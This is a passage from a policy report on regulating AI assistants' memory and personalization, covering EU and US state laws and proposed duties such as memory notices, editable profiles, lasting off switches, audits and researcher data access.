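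### The Digital Fairness Act and American state laws

The Digital Fairness Act is supposed to update EU consumer law for problems such as manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization. The Commission asked about all three in its 2025 public consultation. It had not yet published the proposal when Isola discussed it in November 2026, so it was not known whether the rules on personalization would cover an assistant's memory. Once the proposal is published, Parliament and the member states will still have to agree on it, which usually takes well over a year.

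Some American states have chatbot laws that mostly require a reminder that the user isn't talking to a person. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires one at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The law defines a companion partly by its use of information retained from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, but it doesn't require the company to show users that information. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors.

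California's privacy law is more useful for seeing and correcting a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people's right to know what a business holds about them includes inferences the business made itself. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. From January 2027, state rules will also require businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to explain on request how the tool reached a result. Like the European right, this requirement doesn't cover an assistant's ordinary answers.

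### Proposed duties for assistants that adapt

Researchers and campaigners have proposed or won duties that could close some of these gaps, though most were designed for feeds. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the designation, cites estimates that DSA compliance costs one large platform as much as €260 million a year, and warns that such costs could protect established companies from new rivals. This is a reason to prefer duties that small companies can afford to meet.

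#### A notice when memory shaped an answer

A legal duty would make the assistants' existing source labels consistent, and Chen and colleagues' dashboard shows how a notice could also cover what the model infers. But the app can't identify which memories changed an answer, which also limits ChatGPT's "Sources" panel. For a user with 32 memories, roughly the average in Dash and colleagues' study, testing each memory's influence on a single answer would require generating at least 32 extra answers, and more to allow for random variation.

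Someone who asks 20 questions a day would soon stop reading notices, and a notice that mentions depression could embarrass a user sharing their screen. A small label that opens into a list would avoid most of these problems. The label should describe the listed memories as available to the model, which the app can verify, rather than as the cause of the answer.

#### A record that users can edit

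An editable record is easiest to provide for stored facts, since the large assistants already offer one and the GDPR gives people a right to correct their data. *AfterDeleteBench* found that it is harder to make an edit reach the summaries that repeat the fact. Companies could link each summary to its source records and rewrite it when one of them changes, though this would take more computing and might reduce quality.

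A readable profile also lets a jealous partner or a thief find a user's personal information in one place. Companies can require a password to open it, and the underlying facts are in the chat history anyway. Inferences made within a chat are different, because to show users an estimate of their income, for example, the company would have to calculate and display something it might never have recorded. Some people who tried Chen and colleagues' dashboard worried about privacy. Showing such estimates only on request seems a sensible compromise.

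#### An off switch that lasts

Bits of Freedom won Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting choice of a feed without profiling, and the European Data Protection Board advises platforms to stop profiling people who choose such a feed. If the same principles applied to an assistant, personalization would stay off once a user turned it off, and the app would stop both reading memories and saving new ones.

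The app may still need exceptions, as ChatGPT has for rare safety risks, and the company should have to list them. For users, the main drawback of turning memory off is worse answers. Someone with a nut allergy has to mention it every time they ask for a recipe, and may forget. A switch for each subject would let people keep the allergy and drop everything about their work or relationships, but they would have more settings to find and understand.

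#### Published tests of whether the controls work

Solarova and colleagues propose adding sock-puppet audits to the DSA's yearly checks. For assistants, the equivalent would be to delete a fact, such as a user's diet, and check whether it still affects the answers. If a deleted fact comes up in 1% of later chats, an auditor who runs 300 chats has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Test results would go out of date quickly. Slaughter and May point out that AI services change faster than traditional platforms, and that the DSA requires a new risk assessment before a company launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks assessed. A major redesign of memory could plausibly qualify. Companies could automate the test and run it on each new version, so the burden on users would be small. The greater danger is that a company tunes its product to a known test, which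 is a reason to have outsiders choose some of the facts and questions.

#### Access for researchers

Vermeulen and Lemoine consider researchers' access to OpenAI's data one of the designation's advantages. They cite AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Approved researchers can request internal data, while others, including nonprofits, can get data already publicly accessible on the service. Public data will reveal little about memory, because chats are private.

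Giving researchers access to chats would seriously intrude on users' privacy, and users often write about other people who never agreed to share their information. Researchers can instead work with donated histories, as Dash and colleagues did, or have the company run their code and return only totals. Donors are not a random sample, and totals are harder to check, but both methods avoid handing over millions of conversations. Approval can also be slow. According to PPC Land, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

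These rights don't yet extend to Claude or the Gemini app. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, Burges Salmon expects other assistants that search the web to come under the same rules as ChatGPT, because the Commission classifies services by what they do rather than what their makers call them.

OpenAI will also have to publish its risk assessment and audit. Under the DSA text from the Council of the EU, companies have three months to do this after they receive an audit report, and they can remove confidential information from the public version. If the first audit covers most of 2027, outsiders may not see either document until early 2028.
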